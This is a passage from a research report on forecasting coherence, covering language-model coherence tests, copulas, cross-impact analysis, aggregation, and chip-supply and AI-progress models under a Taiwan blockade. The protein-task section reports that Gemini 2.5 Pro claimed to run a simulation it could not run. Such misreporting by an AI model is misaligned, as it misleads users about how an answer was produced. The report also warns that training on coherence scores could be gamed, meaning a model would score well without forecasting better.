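(An asterisk means that the 95% interval excludes zero. The persistent gap gives more weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average.)

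The two best models missed coherence by less than 2 percentage points on average, even though they could not see their other answers. Gemini and GLM look equally incoherent in the first column, but GLM's gaps mostly varied with the wording, so averaging answers to several wordings should shrink them. Gemini's gaps persisted across wordings and differed in direction from item to item, so a fixed correction would not work.

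All seven models did well when the records stated every number and the task was a simple calculation. They did worst on claims that combined several linked statements and came with purely verbal evidence, such as a statement that careful sources are "almost always" correct. The average gap on these claims was 0.80 for Haiku, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol. "China invades, the fabs stop, AI stalls" also combines several linked statements, and the evidence for it is mostly verbal.

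Two models also gave a conditional forecast when asked for an interventional one. The item concerned batteries from an older and a newer production line, where technicians had not chosen the charging speed at random. Asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if somebody imposed slow charging, DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the rate among batteries that technicians had charged slowly. The right answer was 60.5%, exactly what DeepSeek's answers to the component questions implied. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. These were the only two such errors, but Potash used just five items of this type and named the common cause in each.

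### Where the studies disagree

Paleka and colleagues and Filbry and colleagues found that models often broke the simplest coherence rules, while in Potash's test the probabilities models gave to all versions of a hidden fact added up to almost exactly 100%. Potash's models are newer, which probably explains part of the difference. The tasks also differ, because his items supply all the relevant evidence and many have an answer that a model can calculate, whereas a question about next year's politics requires a guess that may come out differently each time. None of these studies tested models as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 on real events in separate chats. Potash also excluded items with probabilities outside 10% to 90%, so his test would have left out a blockade with a 5% chance of happening.

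Models need some reasoning to do the arithmetic, but beyond that point more of it may not help. In a second experiment, Filbry and colleagues had models identify fictional proteins from measurements. After one measurement, Gemma 4 31B gave the most likely protein a probability of 64.3% without reasoning and 96.7%, the correct figure, with it. Yet in Potash's test, the two most coherent models reasoned least, and when different wordings of one question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent. Reasoning can also go wrong when the arithmetic is too hard. On a version of the protein task that has no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro described running a simulation that it had no means of running, and gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. With access to a programming tool, it ran the simulation and gave 27%.

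### Coherence as a sign of accuracy

If coherent models are also accurate, coherence could substitute for an accuracy score on questions that will not resolve for years. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 coherence checks for this purpose, on questions that resolve by 2028.

Across models, coherence and accuracy are fairly strongly linked. In their study, violations of the conditional check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on one dataset and 0.71 on the other. The 0.92 slightly overstates how well the method works, because it is the highest of the ten checks. Still, the conditional check tracked the Brier score more closely than error rates on a general knowledge test did, which had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across their 15 models. Their accuracy ranking is uncertain, however, because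 most of the Brier scores were too close to distinguish, and some of the models may have learned the actual share prices in training.

Wright and colleagues found no such relationship among people. One likely reason is that language models vary far more in general ability than the people in a typical study, and much more capable models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. Among a few leading models of similar strength, coherence may not help much in deciding which one to trust.

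Coherence gaps can also help identify a single model's weak answers. Within each of the seven models Potash tested, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Answers with a gap above 0.5 had two to five times the error of answers with a gap below 0.1. This is partly automatic, because when two estimates of one probability are far apart, at least one must be wrong, but the gap doesn't show which. The direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, while the answer built from the pieces was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek. A user who asks for everything in one chat also loses this warning, since the model can adjust its answers to agree.

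Forcing a model's answers to agree has not reliably made them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini a question and some logically related ones, finds the coherent prices that a trader would set, and returns the corrected answer. This reduced violations of the rule it corrected for, most of all for negation, but did not reliably improve accuracy or performance on other rules. The correction guarantees a better total score over the linked questions, but the answer to the question of interest can still get worse. In the earlier example, the correction moves A from 50% to 45% and "not A" from 60% to 55%. If A happens, the forecast for A has worsened, although the forecast for "not A" has improved by more.

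Even after the correction, the forecasts can still break the rule. Suppose a model gives a probability of 50% for a question, 60% for a paraphrase of it, and 70% for a paraphrase of that paraphrase. Averaging each forecast with the next gives 55% for the question and 65% for the first paraphrase, which are still ten points apart.

### Coherent and useless

A forecaster who knows nothing can pass seven of the ten checks, including negation, paraphrase and total probability, by answering 50% to every question. She fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and a trader could take 7 cents from her each time. This may be one reason the conditional check tracks accuracy so much better than the total-probability check, which a model can pass by hedging.

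She could pass all ten with a little arithmetic by treating every event as a separate coin toss. She would give a blockade 50%, AI reaching the threshold 50% with or without a blockade, and each of the four combinations 25%. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. No set of bets is guaranteed to profit against either forecaster, but almost any informed trader would win money from both.

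This becomes a practical problem if developers train models to be coherent. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit as a training signal, which is attractive because it can be calculated without knowing outcomes. Paleka and colleagues had already warned that a model could learn to do well on such a measure without forecasting any better. On the share-price questions, a model that gave each band 25% for every stock on every day would get a perfect coherence score, so training would also have to reward accuracy on resolved questions.

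## How to elicit a joint distribution and repair incoherent answers

The simplest way to get coherent forecasts is to ask for only as many numbers as the joint distribution requires. A forecaster who gives only the chance of a blockade and the two conditional forecasts, one with a blockade and one without, cannot contradict herself. But as the number of events grows, even this minimum becomes more than a forecaster can reasonably provide.

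### Five formats

| Format | What the forecaster gives | Numbers for ten yes-or-no events |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | The chance of every combination of outcomes | 1,023 |
| Conditional chain | The chance of each event given every combination of the earlier ones | 1,023 |
| Bayesian network | The chance of each event given only the events that directly affect it | 19 if each has one direct cause, 35 if most have two |
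| Dates by branch | A curve of arrival dates for one event, given every combination of the other nine | 2,047 with three points per curve |
| Copula | The chance of each event, and a correlation for every pair | 55 |

Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible combinations of outcomes. A forecaster would have to estimate the probabilities of 1,023 of them, because all 1,024 must add up to 100%, which determines the last one. At one a minute, this would take about 17 hours, and most of the estimates would be tiny probabilities of long conjunctions, which people tend to overestimate.

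A conditional chain extends the method of giving a condition's probability and two conditional forecasts. For ten events, it needs just as many numbers (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023). The early questions are more natural, but the later ones are not, because each of the last 512 specifies the outcomes of nine other events.

A Bayesian network reduces the number of probabilities to elicit by leaving out links between events. If each event depends directly on only the one before it, ten events need 1 + 9 × 2, or 19 probabilities. If the third and later events each depend on two earlier ones, the total is 1 + 2 + 8 × 4, or 35. The conditional trees from the expert panels are Bayesian networks, and combinatorial markets use Bayesian networks to store prices.

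But every missing arrow is an assumption. A network that runs from blockade (C) to chip shortage (S) to AI progress (A) needs five numbers instead of seven because it assumes that once a forecaster knows whether chips are short, learning of a blockade would not change her forecast of AI progress. That would be wrong if a blockade also led governments to take over AI companies. An organiser can test the assumption by asking whether a shortage caused by an earthquake would affect AI progress differently from one caused by a blockade. If the answer is yes, the network needs an arrow from C to A.

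Events with many direct causes are still a problem, because an event with nine causes needs 512 probabilities. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) describes a shortcut, the noisy-OR gate, which needs only one probability per cause. Suppose a blockade alone would cause a chip shortage 80% of the time and an earthquake alone 30% of the time. If the two act independently, the chance of a shortage when both happen is 1 − 0.2 × 0.7, or 86%. The shortcut fails when causes interact, for example if a blockade kept out the engineers needed to repair the earthquake damage.

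Asking for dates instead of a yes or no covers every deadline at once. On Metaculus, forecasters can draw a probability curve for each branch. The law of total probability then applies separately at each date:

| AI reaches the threshold by the end of | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a blockade (5% likely) | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Without a blockade | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Overall | 29.5% | 49% | 68.75% |

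The rule does not apply to median dates, so averaging "2032 without a blockade" and "2037 with one" gives a number with no clear meaning. Forecasters also need to know which outcomes each branch excludes. In their long-range questions, Andrews and Sarkar told models to assign zero probability to a company being delisted. A question about a blockade needs an equally explicit instruction for futures in which AI reaches the threshold first.

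### Copulas

A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution. Let F(x) be the chance that one quantity is at most x, and G(y) the chance that another is at most y. Any joint distribution H can then be written with some copula K:

H(x, y) = K(F(x), G(y))

If the quantities are independent, K multiplies its two inputs. Otherwise, K describes how they move together. A forecaster can therefore give one distribution for chip output and another for AI test scores, then specify the link between them separately.

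Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, recommend the normal copula. This method converts each variable's value to its percentile, then to the matching point on a normal curve. It assumes these points follow a joint normal distribution with the correlation the forecaster gave, then converts them back to the variables' original scales.

Each yes-or-no event can be modeled as depending on a hidden score that follows a bell curve. A blockade happens if its score is in the top 5%, and AI reaches the threshold if its score is in the top 49%. If the correlation between the scores is −0.24, the chance that AI reaches the threshold given a blockade is about 30%, as in the first table of this report. With a correlation of −0.49 the chance would be 12%, and with 0.01 it would be 50%. An error of 0.25 in the correlation, which is typical of the experiments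 described below, is enough to double a blockade's apparent effect or erase it.

Correlations can also be inconsistent with each other. If C and S have a correlation of 0.9, and S and A have one of −0.9, the correlation between C and A must be between −1 and −0.62. Few people would notice that an answer of −0.3 is impossible given the other two.

The choice of copula matters most for extreme events. Two copulas can have the same overall correlation but give very different chances that both quantities take extreme values at once. Under the normal copula, the two quantities become nearly independent at the far extremes. Werner and colleagues cite its wide use in finance before the 2008 crash as an example of poor practice. In a severe blockade, the quantities could be much more strongly linked than usual.

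### Which format works best

In a pilot study, Clemen and Reilly had 58 students estimate the correlation within each of three pairs of monthly financial returns. The students gave a correlation directly and also answered two indirect questions, such as what percentile they would expect one return to reach if the other was at a stated percentile. After the indirect answers were converted to correlations, all three methods had an average error of about 0.25. On average, the students put the pairs in the right order, but they estimated the strongest correlation, between the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones index, at about 0.8 when it was 0.95.

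A decision can still be sound despite errors of this size. In the same paper's example of an airline owner buying a plane, Clemen and Reilly changed the correlations by 0.25 in every feasible combination. Half of the resulting estimates of average profit were within 7% of the original.

*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000), a larger comparison, tested six methods in two experiments. Asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate method. It produced no mathematically inconsistent answers, and people found it the least difficult. According to Werner and colleagues, asking for joint probabilities was the least accurate, while asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy and among the worst for coherence.

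The tasks in this study were quite different from forecasting a blockade, so its unfavorable result for conditional forecasts may not carry over. The participants were MBA students judging pairs such as height and weight, or a share and its index. A typical conditional question was how likely one quantity was to be above its median if the other was. Most people have a feel for how strongly height and weight go together, but nobody has a population of blockades to draw on. Clemen and Reilly themselves suggest that conditional probabilities may work better for events with few possible outcomes, especially when experts reason from causes, and both conditions apply to Taiwan.

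Two experiments in the review come closer to yes-or-no events. Zagorecki and Druzdzel (2004) let people experiment with three imaginary causes of anti-gravity in a rock and then asked them for the probabilities. A version of the noisy-OR question gave the most accurate results, and asking for every conditional probability gave the least accurate. The simulation may have suited noisy-OR, so the result is weaker evidence for cases where causes interact. Moskowitz and Sarin (1983) found that people's conditional probabilities were often incoherent but improved greatly when people could see a joint probability table, so a table may be a better aid than a questionnaire.

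More recent work suggests that people understand links between variables by counting outcomes. Ungeheuer and Weber (2017) found in *The perception of dependence, investment decisions, and stock prices* that investors notice differences in how closely shares move together, but judge this by how often the shares move in the same direction, not by correlation. Laudenbach, Ungeheuer and Weber (2023) found that investors ignored the correlation between two assets when they read the joint probabilities, but took it into account when they drew sample outcomes from the same distribution.

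An organiser could turn a forecaster's conditional forecasts into counts of imagined futures. The forecaster could then draw a random sample of the futures with a blockade and change her answers if the mix of outcomes looks wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this on geopolitical questions, but it follows Clemen and Reilly's advice to use several methods together. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging across more methods or more experts improved correlation estimates, with diminishing returns.

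### Cross-impact analysis

The futurists Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in the 1960s to address the same problem. Experts list future events, give each a probability, and fill in a grid showing how each event, if it happened, would change the chances of the others. In the early versions, a computer then picks an event at random and decides by a random draw whether it happens. If it does, the computer adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events. It then moves on to another event. Thousands of runs give a new probability for each event and show which events tend to occur together.

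The method makes experts consider every pair, including ones they would otherwise overlook. Its first weakness is that many versions use scores, such as +2 for "moderately more likely", instead of probabilities, and the formula for converting scores to probabilities is somewhat arbitrary.

The simulation can also count the same influence twice. Suppose C has a 50% chance, and A has a 30% chance with C and a 50% chance without it, so A's overall chance is 40%. These forecasts are coherent. But if the simulation lowers A to 30% when C happens and leaves it at 40% when C does not, A will occur in 35% of the runs that decide C first and 40% of the runs that decide A first. Averaging the two orders gives 37.5%. This is too low because the expert's 40% already includes C's effect, and the simulation applies it again. Later versions reduce this problem by also adjusting when an event does not happen.

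Even a correct grid of pairwise probabilities does not determine the joint distribution of three or more events. If three events each have a 50% chance, and each pair has a 25% chance of happening together, the chance of all three can be anything from 0% to 25%. A normal copula also uses only pairwise information, so its answer of 12.5% here depends on the assumption that the joint distribution has a normal copula's form.

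The word "impact" also leaves it unclear whether experts should give conditional or interventional probabilities, and it makes no sense to average the two.

### The nearest coherent set

If a forecaster's answers contradict each other, the best repair is usually to show her the contradiction and ask again. When she isn't available, a computer can make the smallest change that restores coherence. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) traces this rule, the coherent approximation principle, to a 2006 paper by Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi. For forecasts p₁ to pₙ, the nearest coherent set is the coherent set y₁ to yₙ that minimises:

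(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²

Mathematicians call this a projection. Suppose a forecaster gives the usual 5%, 30% and 50%, but puts the overall chance of A at 40% when it should be 49%:

| | Original | Nearest coherent set |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade (C) | 5% | 5.7% |
| A if blockade | 30% | 29.7% |
| A if no blockade | 50% | 45.6% |
| A overall | 40% | 44.7% |

Most of the correction falls on the last two rows, because they forecast almost the same thing but have different values. The forecast for A under a blockade hardly moves, since it has little effect on the total. But the gap between the branches has shrunk from 20 points to 16, even though the contradiction was no reason to think a blockade would matter less.

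The result can be far worse if the forecaster gives the same information as joint probabilities: 5% for C, 1.5% for "C and A", 47.5% for "A without C" and 40% for A. The nearest coherent set changes the 1.5% to 0% and both the 47.5% and the 40% to 43.75%. Subtracting just 1.5 points from the joint probability cuts the chance of A given C, that AI reaches the threshold under a blockade, from 30% to zero. By the theorem from Predd and colleagues, this repair improves the total Brier score of the four forecasts whatever happens, but it loses the one number the organiser cared about.

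A forecaster who knows which of her answers is weakest can do better. If the 40% comes from a large, well-informed crowd, she could keep it and lower both conditional forecasts by nine points, to 21% and 41%, which restores coherence and preserves the 20-point gap. If the 40% was a hasty guess, she should replace it with 49% and change nothing else. Both repairs are coherent, so she has to choose between them based on how she arrived at her numbers.

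Collins, Mandel and colleagues note in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that the nearest coherent set of forecasts is provably unique when the coherence rules involve only addition and subtraction. Their proof does not cover conditional forecasts that must satisfy the law of total probability, because that law multiplies one forecast by another.

### Using the reasoning behind each forecast

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, built a repair method that takes reasons into account. To illustrate the problem, they use forecasts that give a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts can't both be right, and projection changes both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, projection improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, projection makes the first forecast worse,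 because it was exactly right.

The explanations behind the two numbers might show which one to change. In the blockade example, the 40% might be based on last year's test results and the 50% on a model released last week. A reader who saw both explanations would raise the 40%, whereas projection would split the difference.

Yuan and colleagues started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model that could search the web for news. For each question from ForecastBench, another model wrote related questions of three kinds: the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of progressively broader events. The resulting groups averaged about seven questions. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately and explained its answer. A smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read the whole group, with the explanations, and revised the probabilities.

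They trained the smaller model to lower the Brier score on resolved questions, break fewer probability rules, and stay close to the original forecasts. They tested the method on 1,587 later questions, and the table below compares it with some alternatives. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations among alternatives | Change in violations among nested events |
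|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model with explanations | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model without explanations | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Trained model, ten answers to the same question | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 with explanations | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| GPT-5.1 told to obey the rules, without explanations | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 answers | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
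| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |

(The violations among alternatives include those between a question and its opposite.)

On average, projection made the forecasts slightly more accurate, so the election example shows a possible effect on an individual forecast but not a typical one. A clearer reason for caution is that GPT-5.1, when asked to reconcile the numbers without seeing the explanations, produced perfectly coherent forecasts that were less accurate than the originals. Pasting contradictory forecasts into a chatbot and asking it to make them consistent is much the same thing.

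The explanations account for most of the gain in accuracy, because the trained model gained only 2.7% without them. The related questions seem to have contributed little to that gain, but they made the forecasts much more coherent. When the model read ten separate answers to the same question instead of the related questions, its accuracy improved by 8.9%, which is statistically indistinguishable from 9.3%. Averaging ten answers, which requires no training, was also not significantly less accurate than the full method (p = 0.21).

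This is still better than the result of the 2024 method, which adjusted only the numbers and did not reliably improve accuracy. But Yuan and colleagues did not include conditional forecasts. An organiser could derive one by asking for the probabilities of three alternatives, "blockade and A", "blockade without A" and "no blockade", and dividing the first by the sum of the first two. The errors left after the repair are too large for this to work on unlikely events. The total probability of a set of alternatives still differed from 100% by a root-mean-square average of about 15 percentage points, down from 47. An error even a tenth that size would double a joint probability of 1.5% or reduce it to zero.

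### Weighting people by coherence

Even without a record of past accuracy, an organiser can also give less weight to people whose answers are more incoherent. The distance between a person's answers and the nearest coherent set measures how incoherent she is.

One weight researchers have used is e^(−βd), where d is the distance between a forecaster's answers and the nearest coherent ones, and β sets how harsh the penalty is. Suppose one forecaster gives A 50% and "not A" 50%, while a second gives them 70% and 50%. The nearest coherent answers for the second forecaster are 60% and 40%, at a distance of 0.14. With β at 10, the second forecaster's weight is 0.24, compared with 1 for the first. The weighted average of the coherent answers for A is 52%, compared with 55% if both forecasters count equally.

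In this example the method favours somebody who may just be answering 50% to everything. Karvetski and colleagues addressed this problem in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) by asking more questions. Students judged the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one or the other. The first two probabilities should add up to the third. Someone who says 50% to all three breaks this rule, and the nearest coherent answers are 33%, 33% and 67%. Correcting and weighting people's answers improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

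That is the best case, and it comes from 58 students answering general-knowledge questions, not a panel of Taiwan experts. Collins and colleagues also cite some evidence from real forecasts. They report that *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd and colleagues, 2008) found that coherence weighting made group forecasts of sport and the economy more accurate, and that a 2011 study extended the method to American presidential elections. They dispute older studies that found coherent people no more accurate than others, arguing that these studies were too small to detect a link and used a measure of coherence that let errors in opposite directions cancel out.

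The method has two limits. Coherence on one task is a weak predictor of accuracy on another, so an organiser should measure it on questions about conflict and AI, not on a general quiz. Coherence also stops being informative when the format makes it easy to achieve, for example by showing people the joint table.

A good record on single questions also doesn't guarantee skill at judging how their answers are linked. Werner and colleagues describe a rainfall study in which the experts who were best at estimating individual quantities were not the best at judging how those quantities were linked.

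### Averaging coherent forecasters

Even if every member of a panel is perfectly coherent, the panel's averages may not be:

| | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade (C) | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| A if blockade | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| A if no blockade | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| A overall | 47% | 65% | 56% |

Each forecaster obeys the law of total probability, but the averages do not. They imply that the chance of A is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 54%, which is two points away from the average forecast for A. The discrepancy is larger for the chance of A under a blockade. If the organiser instead averages the two joint tables, the chance of "C and A" is the average of 2% and 30%, or 16%. Dividing by the 30% chance of a blockade gives A a 53% chance under a blockade, compared with 40% from averaging the conditional forecasts.

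The 53% is higher because averaging the tables gives forecaster 2 five times as much weight in the blockade branch, since she thought a blockade five times as likely. A blockade would therefore be evidence that she understands the world better, and the extra weight makes sense if her forecasts of conflict and of AI draw on the same knowledge. If she is a China specialist with no particular insight into AI, 40% is the more sensible answer.

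Averaging the tables can also make two events look related when every expert thinks they are unrelated. Suppose one person gives C a 10% chance and A a 20% chance, another gives them 50% and 60%, and both think the two events are unrelated. The averaged table gives A a 40% chance overall but a 53% chance if C happens. An average of several experts' distributions may therefore not fit a Bayesian network, even if all the experts agreed on which arrows to leave out.

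When individual forecasters give incoherent answers, the organiser also has to decide whether to repair them before or after averaging. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) opens with an example in which one epidemiologist gives a flu pandemic a 50% chance and no pandemic 10%, while another gives them 20% and 60%. With the squared-distance method, the pandemic's probability comes out at 50% in either order. If the organiser instead scales each pair to add up to 100%, averaging first gives 50% and repairing first gives 54%.

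A panel on Taiwan and AI could reasonably take the chance of a blockade from the conflict specialists, the effect on chip output from the semiconductor specialists, and the conditional forecasts of AI progress from the AI specialists. The organiser can average each estimate across the specialists who gave it, then calculate the overall chance of A from these averages. The joint forecast is then coherent by construction, and anyone can see whose judgement each part depends on. Organisers should at least publish the rule they used to combine the answers. Werner and colleagues found no description of how experts' answers were combined in 37% of the case studies they reviewed.

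## What models of chip supply and AI progress show

A panel that splits the work this way still has to agree on how one part leads to the next. There are plenty of figures on Taiwan's factories, but estimates of how fewer chips would affect AI progress rest mostly on one formal model, which was not designed for a war scenario.

### From a blockade to a chip shortage

The world depends on Taiwan more for advanced AI chips and packaging than for contract chipmaking overall. Taipei Times (2025) reports a forecast that TSMC would have about 73% of the world's contract chipmaking in 2026. Its share of the most advanced AI chips is over 90%, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90%. The memory attached to the processor during packaging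 comes from three other firms, two of them South Korean, so a blockade of Taiwan would leave much of the memory supply intact but without processors to attach it to.

Making a chip can require more than 1,000 process steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), and the loss of one input can halt everything downstream. China therefore could not simply seize TSMC's factories and run them. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) quote TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, who said an invasion would leave the factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that TSMC's staff could sabotage the factories and that software could be disabled remotely.

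In a blockade, fuel might run out first. Taiwan imports 97.7% of its energy and holds about seven days of liquefied natural gas, according to Advisorpedia's *Oil Spike and Helium Shortage Put Pressure on AI Chip Production*. Gas supplies 30–40% of Taiwan's electricity and TSMC uses about 8% of the total, so the government could keep TSMC's factories running for a while by cutting power to other customers.

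### Installed chips and new factories

Chips already in data centres would keep running, but they typically last only a few years, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out. Suppose they last exactly four, and that the world's stock has been doubling every nine months, in line with Epoch AI's figure for new capacity. Most chips are then young, so even a complete worldwide halt in production would barely shrink the stock at first:

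| Years after the halt | Capacity left | Capacity if growth had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 96 | 252 |
| 2 | 86 | 635 |
| 3 | 62 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 0 | 4,032 |

For two years, nearly all the damage is growth that fails to happen. How bad the later years are depends on factories elsewhere.

TSMC should account for a large share of the $250 billion that Taiwanese companies plan to invest in the United States, according to AmCham Taiwan's *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?* (2026), but a former US official quoted there expects the company to keep its most advanced work in Taiwan. President Trump says he expects the United States to do half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. An older projection, which Finviz repeats from the *New York Times*, put the US share at about 10%, even with $200 billion of new plants by 2030.

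Estimates of the recovery time differ widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one of 20 months for other firms to catch up with TSMC, and another in which world output of microprocessors stays at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The two estimates measure partly different things, the first how long it would take to match TSMC's technology and the second how long it would take to replace its volume. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect a delay of years because rival factories have no free capacity and a chip designed for one factory's process needs rework for another's.

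It is also unclear which country would lose more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would hurt Western AI much more than China's. American imports of Taiwanese AI chips rose from $6.8 billion in 2022 to $110 billion in the year to November 2025, according to the data site Voronoi. But China depends on foreign chips too, and *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States could keep its lead by ending chip sales to China and relying on chips made in Arizona and by Intel. If any country's AI can satisfy event A, a forecaster needs to know both the world's total computing power and the most that one developer could still assemble.

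### From fewer chips to slower progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete at a given reliability. Let L be that length, T the computing power used for training, E the computing power used for experiments, and Q the efficiency of the algorithms. The model has two equations:

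L = F(Q × T)

dQ/dt ∝ Q^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first, task length depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In the second, better algorithms come from experiments, and a positive β means that ideas get harder to find. Task length and computing power both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Given that, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing power would eventually halve that of task length.

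As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where algorithms stay nearly constant. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that their model predicts, but the check covered only two families, and the largest models fell somewhat short of the line.

They then applied OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder thresholds are delayed more because more progress is still needed when the slowdown begins. If the shortfall among the largest models is real, the delays are longer, and the delay for AI that can do one-week tasks is seven years instead of two.

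METR's result from May 2026, 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% reliability, gives a simple example. A month of work, about 167 hours, is 5.75 doublings away. At the seven-month doubling time in the paper, AI would get there in September 2029. With the growth of computing power halved from the start, it would take until early 2033. (Progress since 2024 has been faster than this, so both dates are probably too late.)

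OpenAI's projected slowdown is mild compared with a blockade, which could stop growth altogether. The model's long-run answer in that case is no further progress, but algorithms would not stop improving at once. With E constant, the second equation gives a rate of improvement of:

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β g₀ t)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, which makes g₀ about 1.27. If β is 1, a value chosen here for illustration, this growth rate halves in nine and a half months. Using their estimate of how task length responds to efficiency, the tasks AI can do would become about twice as long over three years, compared with 35 times as long on the old trend. The twofold gain changes only to 2.6-fold if β is 0.5 and to 1.6-fold if β is 2.

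That forecast is probably too bleak, because AI developers could move chips from serving customers to research, or pool them with rivals. The model also assumes that computing power, rather than research labour, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software so quickly that the shortage hardly matters. The model also leaves out the time it takes to install chips and train on them, so progress might not slow at all in the first months of a blockade.

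Almost nobody has modelled the Taiwan case. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* models it informally, but it uses figures from *AI 2027*, which has so far predicted faster progress than has occurred.

### What could speed AI up

War might also bring military money, which could pay for more researchers. Whitfill and colleagues give a version of the model that includes research staff. If computing power stayed flat and staff grew 1.6-fold a year, as at OpenAI, that version implies that task length would eventually double about every five years. Staff would have to grow about sixtyfold a year to keep task length doubling every seven months through hiring alone. AI systems working as researchers could in principle supply that growth, but they run on the same scarce chips.

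Governments could also build factories faster or requisition chips for one large project. Or they might divert chips from AI research to the war effort, one of the delays Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list. A commenter on the Manifold market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* thought a war would be too short for military research to outweigh the loss of chips.

More efficient algorithms are the better hope, but the 95% range for how fast their efficiency is currently growing is about twofold to 37-fold a year. The forecast for AI progress under a blockade therefore depends heavily on a growth rate that nobody has measured well.

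### The Iran war and export controls

The Iran war that began in February 2026 largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, cutting off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. In March, DW's *Iran war triggers helium shortage, hits semiconductor supply* (2026) warned that the shortage could slow global chip production. In April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) forecast that AI chip production would probably continue even if the strait stayed closed for many more months, because chipmakers could outbid almost anyone. Gas prices in Asia had risen by about 70%, but TSMC's entire electricity bill in 2024 was under 3% of its revenue.

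So far that forecast looks right. Helium spot prices more than doubled, but long-term contracts spared chip makers the feared shortage, according to Morningstar's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. TSMC also recycles 80–90% of the helium it uses (TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*). However, China temporarily blocked its helium exports in July (ABC News' *China blocks exports of helium, key for chipmaking, as Iran war* (2026)). By October the spot price had tripled, American exports had risen 70%, and Qatar's main plant still needed at least three years to recover fully, according to 凤凰网's *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026).

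A model that cut chip output in proportion to lost helium would have predicted far too large a drop. That lesson applies only partly to Taiwan, because chipmakers coped with the helium shortage by paying more and buying from America, and a blockade would stop deliveries to TSMC however much it paid. Nvidia also couldn't get more chips by outbidding other buyers if TSMC were unable to make them.

The effect on data centres was more direct. Iran attacked Amazon and Oracle facilities in the Gulf, disrupting some of Amazon's services, and threatened a large site under construction for OpenAI. Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres. It estimated Gulf investment in AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, while total spending may soon exceed $1 trillion.

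American export controls on AI chips are a longer-running shock, but their effect is harder to isolate. The Council on Foreign Relations article reports that Chinese models such as Kimi K3 have narrowed the American lead, and that most people measure it in months. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have done without the controls. A country short of chips can also copy the leader's methods, and American firms accuse Chinese ones of training on their models' outputs. If a blockade also slowed the leaders, there would be less to copy. The small American lead is therefore weak evidence that a worldwide shortage would do little harm.

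### How likely a conflict is

Published probabilities vary with the event, the deadline and the people asked. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected these:

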